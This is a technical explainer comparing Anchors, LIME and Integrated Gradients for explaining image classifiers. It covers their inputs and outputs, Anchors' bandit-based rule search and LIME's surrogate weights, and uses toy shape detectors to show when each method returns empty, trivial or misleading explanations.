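# When local explanations of image classifiers fail: Anchors, LIME and Integrated Gradients compared

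## What do the three methods take in, and what do they return?

Anchors, LIME and Integrated Gradients are methods for explaining why an image classifier gave a particular image its label. An image classifier is a function that turns pixel values into class scores. Google's Inception-V3 network, for example, takes a 299 × 299 × 3 block of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels, and computes a score for every class. A last step usually rescales the raw scores, or logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest score is the top label, though its lead can be small. When Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an Inception network on a photograph containing an acoustic guitar, "electric guitar" came first with 0.32, ahead of "acoustic guitar" with 0.24 and "Labrador" with 0.21.

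A local explanation is an account of why a model gave its output for one particular input. It may not hold for other inputs, unlike a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over a range of inputs. To show how local explanations can be useful, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. Their 20 training photographs had snow behind every wolf and behind no husky, so the classifier learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it. After they saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 trusted it, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experimenters already knew what the classifier had learned, but a user normally doesn't, and so depends on the explanation being faithful. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what the classifier computes, whereas a plausible one may not.

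The explanations in that experiment came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which the same 2016 paper introduced. LIME fits a simple linear model, the surrogate, to the classifier's behaviour around one image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), at Google, introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They had found no experiment that could distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model, so they listed properties an explanation should have and derived the method from them. The LIME team developed Anchors because a linear model fitted near one input doesn't show how far from that input it applies. They first sketched the method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), and *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the linear model with a rule that has explicit limits.

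The three methods need different access to the classifier. Anchors needs only labels, because its search checks whether an altered copy of the image keeps the original label. LIME needs a number to fit, normally the score of one class, though a 1 or 0 for whether the image gets that label also works. It explains each class separately, so "electric guitar" and "Labrador" take one run each. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Alibi's *Introduction*, which covers an open-source library of explanation methods, calls methods that need only outputs black-box and those that need the model's internals white-box. White-box methods are typically faster, but they don't work with many models. For example, a decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

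### Altered copies of the image

Anchors and LIME both feed the classifier altered copies of the image and record how its output changes. Altering pixels one at a time would take far too long, so both methods first divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and treat each patch as one feature. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of about 60 superpixels per image with quickshift, LIME's default segmentation algorithm. Quickshift groups pixels by colour and position, without using the classifier.

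How the image is cut into regions affects how consistent LIME's explanations are. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on scanned invoices, budgets and forms and compared how it ranked the regions from run to run. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with quickshift and 0.93 with boxes drawn around the text. Part of that gap probably comes from the number of regions, since agreement fell steadily when the same boxes were combined with increasingly fine grids. Still, they rightly count the cut as part of the explanation method, because it determines which regions an explanation can include.

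Masking a superpixel means replacing its content to simulate its absence. LIME fills the superpixel with its own average colour by default, but users can choose a fixed colour such as black. For Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues pasted in the matching part of another photograph, which produced beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies. These replacements only approximate absence, and averaging leaves a superpixel of uniform colour unchanged, however much the classifier depends on it.

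The perturbation distribution is the random process that decides which superpixels to mask. In the version of LIME that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed, it amounts to a fair coin toss for each superpixel. Write zⱼ = 1 if superpixel j stays and zⱼ = 0 if it goes. A pixel u inside superpixel j then takes the value

zⱼ · xᵤ + (1 − zⱼ) · rᵤ,

where x is the original image and r the replacement. With d superpixels there are 2ᵈ possible copies. Anchors also draws from a restricted version of the distribution, which holds the superpixels named in a candidate rule fixed and alters only the others. The share of those restricted copies that keep the original label is the rule's precision. A rule qualifies as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.95.

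Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of any signal. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the classifier scores near zero, and they use a black image for object recognition. The method takes gradients at points along the straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, these points are copies of the image at increasing brightness, so all regions are dimmed together. LIME and Anchors instead test images in which randomly chosen superpixels are fully replaced and the rest are left intact.

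### Three outputs for one photograph

Suppose Inception-V3 assigns the label "beagle" to a photograph of a dog lying on a sofa, and segmentation divides the photograph into 60 superpixels. The numbers that follow are invented.

Anchors returns a rule, such as "if the superpixels on the muzzle, the left ear and the collar are visible, the label is 'beagle'". The rule comes with a precision, say 0.97, and a coverage, here 0.125, because each superpixel has a one-in-two chance of being kept and all three are kept one time in eight. The user sees the photograph blacked out except for those three patches. Anchors doesn't rank the three or give a number for the other 57.

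LIME returns a signed weight for every superpixel, such as +0.31 for the muzzle, +0.18 for the ear and −0.06 for a cushion. A negative weight means the region's presence lowers the surrogate's "beagle" score. The usual display highlights only the five largest positive weights, so most users never see the cushion's weight.

Integrated Gradients returns a signed value for every pixel in every colour channel, 268,203 in all. Summing over the channels gives one value per pixel, 89,401 in all, which software draws as a heat map. Per-pixel values can show patterns that superpixels hide. On a retinal scan graded for diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them. A superpixel covering the whole lesion would have averaged these values together.

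| | Anchors | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs from the classifier | Top label | Score of one class | Gradient of that score at every pixel |
| Altered images | Some superpixels masked | Some superpixels masked | Whole image blended with the baseline |
| Returns | A set of superpixels, with precision and coverage | A signed weight per superpixel | A signed value per pixel |
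| Size of the output in the beagle example | 3 superpixels out of 60 | 60 weights | 89,401 values |

An attribution is a number that measures how much a pixel or region contributes to the model's score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines an attribution method's output as a vector with one signed contribution per feature. LIME and Integrated Gradients return such a vector but Anchors does not, which makes it awkward to apply the same tests to all three.

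### Two meanings of "coverage"

The coverage of 0.125 in the beagle example measures how widely one rule applies. Ribeiro and colleagues define coverage as the probability that a rule holds for a sample from the perturbation distribution. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses real data instead, defining an explanation's individual coverage as the fraction of images in the set that it applies to. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) reports coverage for both the dataset and artificial examples. For image anchors, only coverage on artificial examples makes sense, because the superpixel on this beagle's ear has no counterpart in another photograph.

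Coverage can also mean the share of inputs for which a method finds any explanation. This usage is common in work on counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would alter the prediction. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) uses "perfect coverage" to mean that an algorithm can explain every prediction. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) reports coverage over 500 cases, with rival methods ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the model and the data. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a review of 100 systems, found coverage results for only 22% of them, under differing definitions.

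Rule coverage is the share of altered images, or of a dataset, to which a rule applies. Explanation rate is the share of images for which a method returns a result that is neither empty nor trivial by a stated test. The two can differ widely. On tables of personal and loan data, the average anchor in the 2018 paper applied to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test cases, depending on the dataset and model, although the search can produce some rule for every prediction.

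### Missing, empty, trivial and wrong outputs

An output is missing when the search fails or runs out of time. This is a serious problem for some counterfactual methods but a minor one for these three. LIME always returns weights, and Integrated Gradients always returns a map. Anchors can always fall back on a rule that names every superpixel, though it may need a great many samples to reach that rule.

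Each method can return an empty output, which highlights no part of the image. For Anchors, this is a rule with no conditions, displayed as a black picture, with a rule coverage of 1. It means that the label almost always stays the same, whatever the masking removes. Users evidently mistake it for a bug, since Seldon's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the Alibi library lists it as expected behaviour. The equivalent in LIME is a set of weights all at or near zero, and in Integrated Gradients it is a blank map.

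An output is trivial if it picks out everything. For example, a rule that includes the whole image is perfectly precise, because the only copy that satisfies it is the image itself, but it doesn't show which part mattered. Near-trivial rules tend to occur near the classifier's decision boundary, where small changes flip the label. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, from census data, the model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor had to include nine of the twelve recorded facts about him.

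Anchors therefore returns an empty rule when hardly anything can change the label, and a trivial rule when almost anything can. The two are easy to confuse in practice. Brughmans and colleagues discuss customs officers who screen declarations for fraud, and warn that a prediction without an explanation may look like one the model is unsure of. An officer who read a black anchor picture that way would be wrong, because the picture is black when hardly anything can change the label.

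The remaining kind of failure is an output that is present but wrong. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME still assigns a weight to every superpixel, but no set of present and absent regions can express that the whole picture is brown. LIME's linear surrogate can also fit the model poorly. In benchmarks on classification and regression tasks, *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that it systematically failed to reproduce the prediction at the input it was explaining. Users can see when an output is missing, empty or trivial, but they can't tell by looking that it is wrong. One precaution is to measure the surrogate's fit for each image and interpret the weights accordingly, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) does for LIME.

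### A detector with a known answer

Spotting a wrong explanation is easiest when the right one is already known. Garreau and Mardaoui used a classifier simple enough for that, a shape detector for greyscale images. It outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the image contains the shape, that the shape is spread over p of the d superpixels, and that masking means painting a superpixel black. Blacking out any one of the p superpixels then switches the detector off, and nothing done to the other d − p has any effect. Number the superpixels so that the shape occupies the first p. On any altered copy, the output is

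f(z) = z₁ · z₂ · … · zₚ.

The label is "shape" when f = 1 and "no shape" when f = 0.

In the easy case, p = 3 and d = 10, and the detector outputs 1 on 128 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible copies, or one in eight. In the harder case, p = 8 and d = 20, and it outputs 1 on only 4,096 of 1,048,576 copies, or one in 256. A random sample of a thousand copies would then include about four on which the detector outputs 1.

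This detector jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, which leaves Integrated Gradients no slopes to work with. A smooth version fixes that. Let bⱼ be the brightness of region j, anywhere from 0 (black) to 1 (fully lit), and let the score be the product of the brightnesses of the p shape regions:

g(b) = b₁ · b₂ · … · bₚ.

Every region has brightness 1 in the image to be explained, so its score is 1, and the black baseline scores 0. Dimming one shape region to half brightness halves the score. Dimming all of them to half brings it down to 0.125 when p = 3 and to about 0.004 when p = 8. g and f agree exactly on copies where each region is fully lit or black, so Anchors and LIME get the same outputs from either version. Each region has a single brightness, so Integrated Gradients returns one value per region, which can be compared directly with LIME's weights. With p = 2, g is the function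 x₁x₂ that Sarpong and Commey use to show how two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong.

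## How does Anchors find its rule, and when is the rule empty or the whole image?

Anchors looks for a rule that combines high precision with high rule coverage. To write these two measures as formulas, let x be the image, f(x) its top label and A a set of superpixels. An altered copy z satisfies A if every superpixel in A is intact in z. Precision is then:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A).

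Rule coverage is:

cov(A) = P(z satisfies A).

Among the rules that are precise enough, Ribeiro and colleagues look for the one with the highest coverage:

maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here τ is the precision threshold and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong about whether the rule meets it. An image with 60 superpixels has 2⁶⁰ possible copies, so the algorithm can only estimate precision from a sample, and that sample can make a poor rule look good by chance. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules but keeps the same objective.

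For images, the objective is simpler. If a fair coin toss decides whether each superpixel stays, a rule with k superpixels has coverage 2⁻ᵏ, whichever superpixels they are. The rule with the highest coverage is then the shortest one, and an image anchor's coverage gives no information beyond its number of superpixels. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), a theoretical study of Anchors on text, describes the same shortcut in the default code, which looks for the fewest words and doesn't compute coverage during the search.

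### The search

The search starts from the empty rule, which every altered copy satisfies. In the first round, each superpixel is a candidate rule on its own. The algorithm estimates the precision of every candidate, keeps the best, and in the next round extends it by each of the remaining superpixels. It stops when a rule meets the threshold.

Comparing the candidates takes the most computation, because the classifier must run once on each altered copy. Giving every candidate the same number of copies would waste most of them on clearly poor candidates. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each candidate is a machine, and each pull means making a copy that satisfies the candidate, running the classifier on it and recording whether the label stayed the same.

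Their bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, maintains an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. If a share p̂ of n copies kept the label, the bounds are the largest and smallest values of q for which

n · [p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q))] ≤ β.

The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true precision of q would fit the observed share. The constant β controls how cautious the bounds are. In Seldon's Alibi library, β starts at about 13 when there are ten candidates and δ is 0.1. A candidate that kept the label on 25 of 100 copies could then have a precision from 0.08 to 0.50. With 250 of 1,000 copies, the range is still about 0.18 to 0.33.

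At each step, KL-LUCB draws more copies for only two candidates, the current leader and the rival with the highest upper bound on precision. It stops once the rival's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the leader's lower bound. The chosen candidate's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's with probability at least 1 − δ.

Every candidate in a round may be poor, so even the leader may be far from an anchor. The algorithm therefore checks the leader against τ, and draws more copies while τ lies between the leader's two bounds.

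A search that keeps only one rule at a time can't undo a bad choice. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which carries the best B rules from each round into the next and returns the qualifying rule with the highest coverage. Once the search has found a qualifying rule, it discards candidates with lower coverage, so for images it normally ends at the first rule length where any rule in the beam qualifies.

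### The settings people actually run

The README of *Anchor*, the software package for the 2018 paper, lists support for text and tables and includes an offer to add image code if there is enough interest. Anyone who wants image anchors is therefore likely to use Alibi. Its defaults, listed in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_image*, are looser than the paper's settings. Seldon loosened them further in *Anchor explanations for ImageNet*, a worked example in which Inception-V3 labels a photograph of a cat "tabby" with a probability of 0.82.

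| | 2018 paper | Alibi defaults for images | Alibi's cat example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold τ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepted risk δ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tolerance ε | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Beam size B | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Replacement for masked superpixels | Another photograph | Average colour | Average colour |

(Alibi's name for the tolerance is "tau", which invites confusion with the τ of the paper.)

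A beam size of 1 makes the search greedy, an approach Ribeiro and colleagues had moved away from. Alibi also accepts rules more readily. The paper requires the lower bound on precision to exceed 0.95, whereas Alibi's code accepts a rule if its measured precision is at least 0.95 and the lower bound exceeds 0.90. An Alibi anchor therefore probably has a precision above 0.90, which is weaker than the formal objective suggests.

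The paper's pseudocode and Alibi's code also differ in how they handle the empty rule. In the pseudocode for the beam search, the first rules tested for precision already contain one condition. Alibi's code tests the empty rule first, on 100 altered copies. If the lower bound on its precision exceeds τ, the function returns the empty rule and marks the search as a success.

### The shape detector

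The shape detector from the previous section shows how this search behaves. It needs all p shape regions intact. As before, masking a superpixel means painting it black.

In the easy case, with p = 3 shape regions among d = 10, the empty rule has a precision of 1/8. Fixing one of them raises precision to 1/4, while fixing an irrelevant region leaves it at 1/8. Each further shape region doubles it again:

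| Shape regions in the rule | Precision | Precision if the last addition had been irrelevant | Rule coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | – | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The search stops at three, with the right answer. The rule contains exactly the regions that the detector uses, and its coverage is 1/8.

Even here, the guarantee allows Anchors to pick an irrelevant region in the first round, because a shape region's precision is only 0.125 higher, which is within Alibi's tolerance of 0.15. In practice the bandit would almost certainly pick a shape region. Because the three shape regions have the same precision, KL-LUCB has to draw roughly a thousand copies for each of them before their bounds are close enough for it to stop. By then an irrelevant region has almost no chance of having the highest estimated precision.

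The harder case has p = 8 shape regions among d = 20. The empty rule's precision is 1/256, and adding a shape region raises it to only 1/128, a difference of 0.004, which is far below any of the tolerances in use. The bandit also stops much sooner than in the easy case, because its bounds are narrow when hardly any copies keep the label. After about 150 copies per candidate, the upper bounds have mostly fallen below 0.15. On average, the detector labels 1.2 of those 150 copies "shape" if the candidate is a shape region and 0.6 if it isn't, so which candidate scores highest depends largely on chance.

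The advantage of a correct choice doubles with every shape region already in the rule. The search is protected from a wrong choice only when this advantage exceeds the tolerance. That first happens at the sixth shape region with the paper's tolerance of 0.1, at the seventh with Alibi's default of 0.15, and at the eighth with the 0.25 used in the cat example. Ordinary sampling will probably find the right regions well before then, but the first two or three additions are close to guesswork.

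An irrelevant region that enters the rule never leaves it. The search continues until the rule contains all eight shape regions, because with seven the precision is still 1/2. Three early mistakes would produce a rule of 11 superpixels, more than half the image, with a coverage of 1/2,048 compared with 1/256 for the correct rule. The larger rule has a precision of exactly 1, so it passes every check. A beam of ten rules makes it more likely that at least one has no mistakes, but the guarantee for a beam has the same tolerance.

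Lopardo and colleagues found the same gap between the objective and the search when they applied Anchors to text. They proved that an exhaustive version, which examines every possible rule and uses each rule's exact precision, never includes a word that the classifier ignores, whereas the default implementation sometimes does. They have no such theorem for images, but the detector shows that the problem isn't limited to text.

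### Why the rule comes out empty

Seldon explains an empty rule as a sign that no salient subset of features is necessary for the prediction. This is correct, but readers can easily infer too much from it, because a label may stay the same under masking for several different reasons.

The rule may be empty because the classifier really is insensitive to the image's content. The detector behaves this way on any image without the shape. Painting regions black can't create bright pixels, so every altered copy gets the label "no shape" and the empty rule has a precision of 1. Anchors will generally be empty for any label that a classifier assigns whenever evidence is lacking.

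Class imbalance, which Seldon gives as a typical cause, often works through such default labels. In tables, it can distort the search more directly, because the altered copies borrow values from the training data. Goerke and Lang show this with a cervical cancer dataset in their textbook introduction to Anchors. When they drew the replacement values from a subset in which most cases were cancer, predictions varied more and the search could identify important features, but coverage then described that subset. Image anchors don't draw on the training data unless the user supplies photographs to paste in, so rebalancing the data could help them only by changing the classifier.

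Redundant evidence also produces empty rules. Suppose the detector instead outputs 1 if any of the eight shape regions is intact. All eight disappear together in only one copy out of 256, so the empty rule has a precision of 0.996 and the user sees a black picture. The usual reading of an empty rule is most misleading here, because the detector still depends on those eight regions and nothing else. Lopardo and colleagues showed this effect with a text classifier that required both "very" and "good". When a review contained "very" four times, the word appeared in the anchor, but it disappeared from most anchors when they added a fifth occurrence, because at least one of the five survives in 31 altered texts out of 32. A photograph with a repeated texture, such as a zebra's stripes, might well produce the same effect.

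In such cases, the rule depends heavily on the masking rate, even when the image and classifier stay the same. Alibi masks each superpixel with probability 0.5 by default, but users can change this. At 0.8, it masks all eight regions in 17% of copies. The empty rule's precision then falls to 0.83, and the search continues until it finds a rule with one shape region.

Masking can also fail to remove anything, because Alibi fills each masked superpixel with its average colour, which barely changes a superpixel that was already nearly uniform. Masking every superpixel turns a photograph into a mosaic in roughly the original colours, and the mosaic gets closer to the photograph as the number of superpixels grows. If the detector's shape regions are uniformly bright, every copy gets the label "shape", and the anchor is empty even for the original detector, which needs all eight regions. Running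 the search again with the masked superpixels filled with black or with parts of other photographs would reveal this.

When the empty rule's precision is only slightly above the threshold, whether Anchors returns it depends partly on chance. With Alibi's defaults, at least 99 of the first 100 copies have to keep the label for the lower bound on precision to exceed 0.95. An empty rule with a true precision of 0.97 satisfies the formal objective, but it passes this test in only about one run in five. In the other four, the search continues and typically returns a rule with a single superpixel. At a true precision of 0.99, about three runs in four end with an empty rule. Unless the user fixes the random seed, the same image can therefore produce a black picture (the empty rule) in one run and a single superpixel, such as a patch of sofa, in another.

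That patch may not mean much either. If the label survives nearly all masking, many one-superpixel rules qualify and the search has little basis for choosing among them. Lopardo and colleagues measured a similar effect in reviews by comparing each anchor with the words that a logistic classifier weighted most heavily. They used the Jaccard index, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. On Yelp reviews, the average overlap was 0.35 for all positive predictions but 0.80 when the classifier gave a probability below 0.75. They attribute the difference to easy predictions, for which many anchors qualify and the choice among them is nearly random. A short anchor for a confident prediction is therefore weaker evidence about the classifier than it appears.

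### Why the rule covers most of the image

The search always ends because a rule that includes the whole image always qualifies, but the rule it finds may include all or nearly all of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues expect such long rules for very rare classes and near the decision boundary.

A counting classifier shows how the distance from the boundary affects the length of the rule. Suppose an image has 20 equally important regions and keeps its label while at least m are intact. If m = 6, the label survives 98% of random maskings, and the rule is empty. If m = 10, the rule needs six regions, since fixing any six raises precision to 0.97 and fixing five gives only 0.94. If m = 19, the image is close to the boundary, since losing two regions flips the label, and the rule must contain 19 regions. The classifier treats all regions alike in each case, so the length of the rule reflects how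 much the image can lose before its label changes and does not show which regions matter more.

*Anchors on ResNet*, a student project at Carleton College, reports what looks like this pattern on real photographs. When the image network's confidence was above 0.8, the anchors generally picked out the animal's head and body. Below 0.6, they still included the sensible parts, but often also much of the background. Changing the precision threshold made the anchors more or less concise, but the best threshold differed from image to image. The project is small and the students judged the anchors by eye, so it illustrates the difficulty but doesn't measure it.

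However, a classifier that needs many regions at once has no short sufficient rule, no matter how confident it is in the label. The detector with p = 8 gives its image the highest possible score, but the correct rule contains 8 of the 20 superpixels. If the shape covered all 20, the correct rule would be the whole image.

For rare classes, the altered copies are part of the problem. Seldon explains that in tabular data, replacement values come mostly from the common classes, so the search has to hold many features fixed before the rare label becomes stable. Pasting in other photographs can have a comparable effect on images. If a car door replaces a bird's wing, the classifier may easily choose another label with a thousand classes available. Average-colour masking avoids introducing new objects but sometimes removes nothing.

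Long rules can also come from mistakes in the search, as with the 11 superpixels above, or from the segmentation. By default, Alibi sets its segmentation algorithm to produce about ten superpixels, so a rule with four of them covers around 40% of the image. The Carleton students couldn't always tell whether background had entered an anchor through the search or because the animal had no superpixels of its own. A practical test is to repeat the search with a smaller tolerance and a larger beam. A region that the label requires will appear in every run, and regions that appear in only some runs are probably irrelevant or interchangeable.

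Alibi's coverage figure is not very useful for very long rules. Alibi estimates it from 10,000 altered copies, and a rule with 14 superpixels matches fewer than one of them on average. The reported coverage is therefore often exactly zero, although the true value is about 0.00006.

### When no rule qualifies

Alibi has an optional limit on the number of superpixels in a rule. A user who wants shorter anchors might set it to five. With this limit, the algorithm can't guarantee a rule that meets the threshold, because the search may end before finding one.

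When this happens, Alibi's code logs a warning, marks the search as unsuccessful and returns a rule anyway. It picks the rule with the highest estimated precision among the best rules from every round, although Seldon's reference page describes the returned rule as the failed rule with the highest coverage. The rule with the highest coverage would usually contain a single superpixel, while the one with the highest precision tends to be among the longest the limit allows.

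For the detector with p = 3 and a limit of two, the function would return two of the three shape regions, with a precision of 0.5. With p = 8 and a limit of five, the best available precision is 1/8. The user would see five patches on a black background, but on average the detector would give the original label to only one in eight copies that keep those patches intact. Anyone who sets a size limit should therefore read the precision before looking at the picture.

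Without a limit on its size, a rule for an image can't fail its own test as long as the classifier gives the same answer each time, because the search can always extend the rule to the whole image. In its warning, Seldon attributes the failure to the way the software divides numerical features into bins, which affects tables but not superpixels. So a size limit turns a long but valid rule into a short one that fails its own test, and it is debatable whether that is an improvement.

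### Filling the gaps with realistic images

Precision describes how the classifier behaves on altered copies of the image, and hardly any of these look like photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues found that Inception-V3 gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for some of their pasted images. But they called the perturbation distribution quite unrealistic and warned against using it to compare explanations across images. A classifier may respond to the edges and odd combinations that pasting creates, and this alone can make a rule shorter or longer.

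In *GANchors*, David, Keane and Noh (2019) tried to replace the pasted images with plausible ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to turn random vectors into images resembling its training data. To test a candidate rule, their method starts from a random vector and adjusts it until the generated image matches the original closely enough on the superpixels in the rule. It then pastes the original superpixels over the generated ones and gives the result to the classifier. Different starting vectors lead to different images, all containing the same original superpixels.

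They first tried this on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with 15 segments per image, one test image per digit and three runs on each. Pasting in random images gave anchors with an average of 4.2 segments and a precision of 0.982. The best GAN version gave anchors with an average of 1.63 segments and a precision of 0.993, but each explanation took far longer. For a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, the anchors were mostly the mouth, the lower face or both, and all the anchors they show had a precision of 1.0.

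David and colleagues point out a reason to doubt that the shorter, more precise rules are an improvement. If the fixed segments contain a curve found only in a handwritten 2, the GAN completes it into a 2 every time. The classifier then receives only 2s and keeps its label, whether or not it uses that curve. The segment in the anchor may just occur together with the pixels that the classifier relies on.

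Suppose a GAN has learned from images in which the shape is always either complete or absent. If Anchors fixes one of the shape detector's three regions, the GAN fills in the other two, so the detector outputs 1 on every copy and the one-region rule has a precision of 1. With black masking, the same rule has a precision of 1/4, because the detector needs all three regions. The one-region rule holds for images like those in the GAN's training data, where one region guarantees the others, but it omits two of the regions the detector needs.

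So realistic filling changes the question as well as the quality of the images. A user who wants to know when the label will hold on natural photographs has good reason to prefer it, but one who wants to know which pixels the classifier uses may be better served by crude masking, despite its artefacts. Realistic filling also needs a GAN that covers the classifier's data. David and colleagues turned to faces after finding that the best GANs for ImageNet, which generate one chosen class at a time, rarely produced a close enough match. They chose by eye how close the match had to be. If this setting is too strict, the generated images hardly differ from one another and almost any rule will pass.

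## How does LIME fit its linear model, and when do its weights mean little?

LIME fits one linear equation to the classifier's scores on all the altered copies at once, so unlike Anchors, it has no search that could go wrong. It is harder to tell when the resulting weights are informative.

### From photograph to five highlighted regions

Garreau and Mardaoui describe the steps of LIME's image version. The default settings are in LIME's reference code, which is available as plain text on uithub.

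LIME uses Quickshift to divide the image into d superpixels, then makes 1,000 copies of the image. For each superpixel j in copy i, a fair coin toss sets zᵢⱼ to 1 (keep) or 0 (mask). By default, a masked superpixel is filled with its own average colour, although the code's documentation describes the default as the average colour of the whole image. The classifier then scores each copy i, giving yᵢ.

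Since the explanation is meant to be local, copies closer to the original count for more. If sᵢ superpixels are masked in copy i, its distance from the original is

Dᵢ = 1 − √(1 − sᵢ/d),

and its sample weight is

πᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / 2ν²).

The bandwidth ν, 0.25 by default, controls how quickly the sample weight falls with distance. At that default, a copy with a quarter of its superpixels masked has a sample weight of 0.87. The weight falls to 0.50 with half of them masked and to 0.14 with three quarters masked.

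The sample weights do little to make LIME local, because the coin tosses mask about half of the superpixels in nearly every copy. With 60 superpixels, only about one copy in 15,000 keeps at least three quarters of them, and most sample weights fall between 0.3 and 0.7. LIME therefore describes how the classifier behaves on half-masked images much more than on slightly altered ones.

The surrogate is the linear model that minimises

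Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ².

The first term measures how far the surrogate's scores are from the classifier's. The second, the ridge penalty, pulls the region weights βⱼ towards zero, which keeps them from growing large just to fit noise. Its strength λ is 1 by default. The intercept β₀ is the surrogate's score for a copy of the image with every region masked.

By default, the display function picks the five superpixels with the largest positive weights and marks them on the photograph.

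### What the weights settle on

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's weights settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows, and they derived a formula for those values. Their proof requires a number of copies that grows with d⁷ · exp(4/ν²). At the default bandwidth, the exponential alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the proof does not guarantee that a run with 1,000 copies will come close to those values. But in their own test on a handwritten digit, five runs of 1,000 copies each gave weights close to the predicted values.

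The formula becomes much simpler when the bandwidth is large and all copies count equally:

βⱼ = 2 (E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f]).

E[f] is the average score over all copies, and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is the average over copies that keep region j. Because each region is masked half the time, the weight for region j equals the average score with that region intact minus the average with it masked. This difference is probably the best plain reading of a LIME weight. It averages over random states of all the other regions, so it can differ greatly from the change in score caused by masking region j alone in the original photograph.

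By default, DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the same code, draws 5,000 copies and sets the bandwidth to 25, which makes all the sample weights practically 1.

### The shape detector

The shape detector outputs 1 only when all p shape regions are intact. Among the copies that keep shape region j, one in 2ᵖ⁻¹ also keeps the other p − 1. If region j is masked, the output is always 0. At large bandwidth, each shape region therefore gets a weight of 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, and every other region gets 0 because keeping it doesn't change the average output.

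| At large bandwidth | p = 3, d = 10 | p = 8, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each shape region | 0.25 | 0.0078 |
| Weight of each irrelevant region | 0 | 0 |
| Surrogate's score for the original image (true score 1) | 0.5 | 0.035 |
| Surrogate's score for the all-black image (true score 0) | −0.25 | −0.027 |
| R² | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Expected copies showing the whole shape, out of 1,000 | 126 | 4.9 |

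R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate reproduces. For this detector, it equals p/(2ᵖ − 1). At the default bandwidth, the weights of the shape regions are somewhat larger, about 0.33 and 0.012, and those of the irrelevant regions stay close to zero.

In the easy case LIME finds exactly the right regions, as Anchors did. In the harder case the limit still separates relevant from irrelevant regions perfectly, but the weights are tiny. The classifier depends completely on each of the eight regions, but a user who sees a weight of 0.008 for one of them would probably conclude that it hardly matters.

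In practice, LIME also has to estimate these weights from very few informative copies. Of 1,000 random copies, about four show the whole shape. The reference code replaces the first random copy with the unmasked image, which raises the expected number from 3.9 to 4.9. But the unmasked image contains every region, so it doesn't help distinguish them. At large bandwidth, it adds about 0.002 to every region's weight, whether or not the region belongs to the shape. This leaves the ranking much the same but makes irrelevant regions more likely to get a positive weight.

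The ranking depends on the remaining copies. Suppose that four masked copies show the whole shape. All eight shape regions are intact in all four, and each irrelevant region has a one-in-sixteen chance of being intact in all four too. With 12 irrelevant regions, at least one will look as relevant as the shape regions a little over half the time. In an image with 60 superpixels, 52 are irrelevant, and about three of them will. In roughly 2% of runs, no masked copy shows the shape, so the sample contains no evidence about which regions matter.

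Users can keep the whole shape visible in more copies by masking fewer superpixels. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* used 1,200 copies and kept each superpixel with probability 0.7. For the detector with p = 8, these settings would give about 69 copies with the whole shape, and would raise the weight of each shape region from 0.008 to 0.08 and R² from 0.03 to 0.21.

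When the evidence is redundant, however, lighter masking makes the weights even smaller. Suppose the detector instead outputs 1 if *any* of the eight regions is intact. With fair coin tosses, each region's weight is again 1/128, because masking it matters only when the other seven are masked too. With a keep probability of 0.7, the weight drops to about 0.0002.

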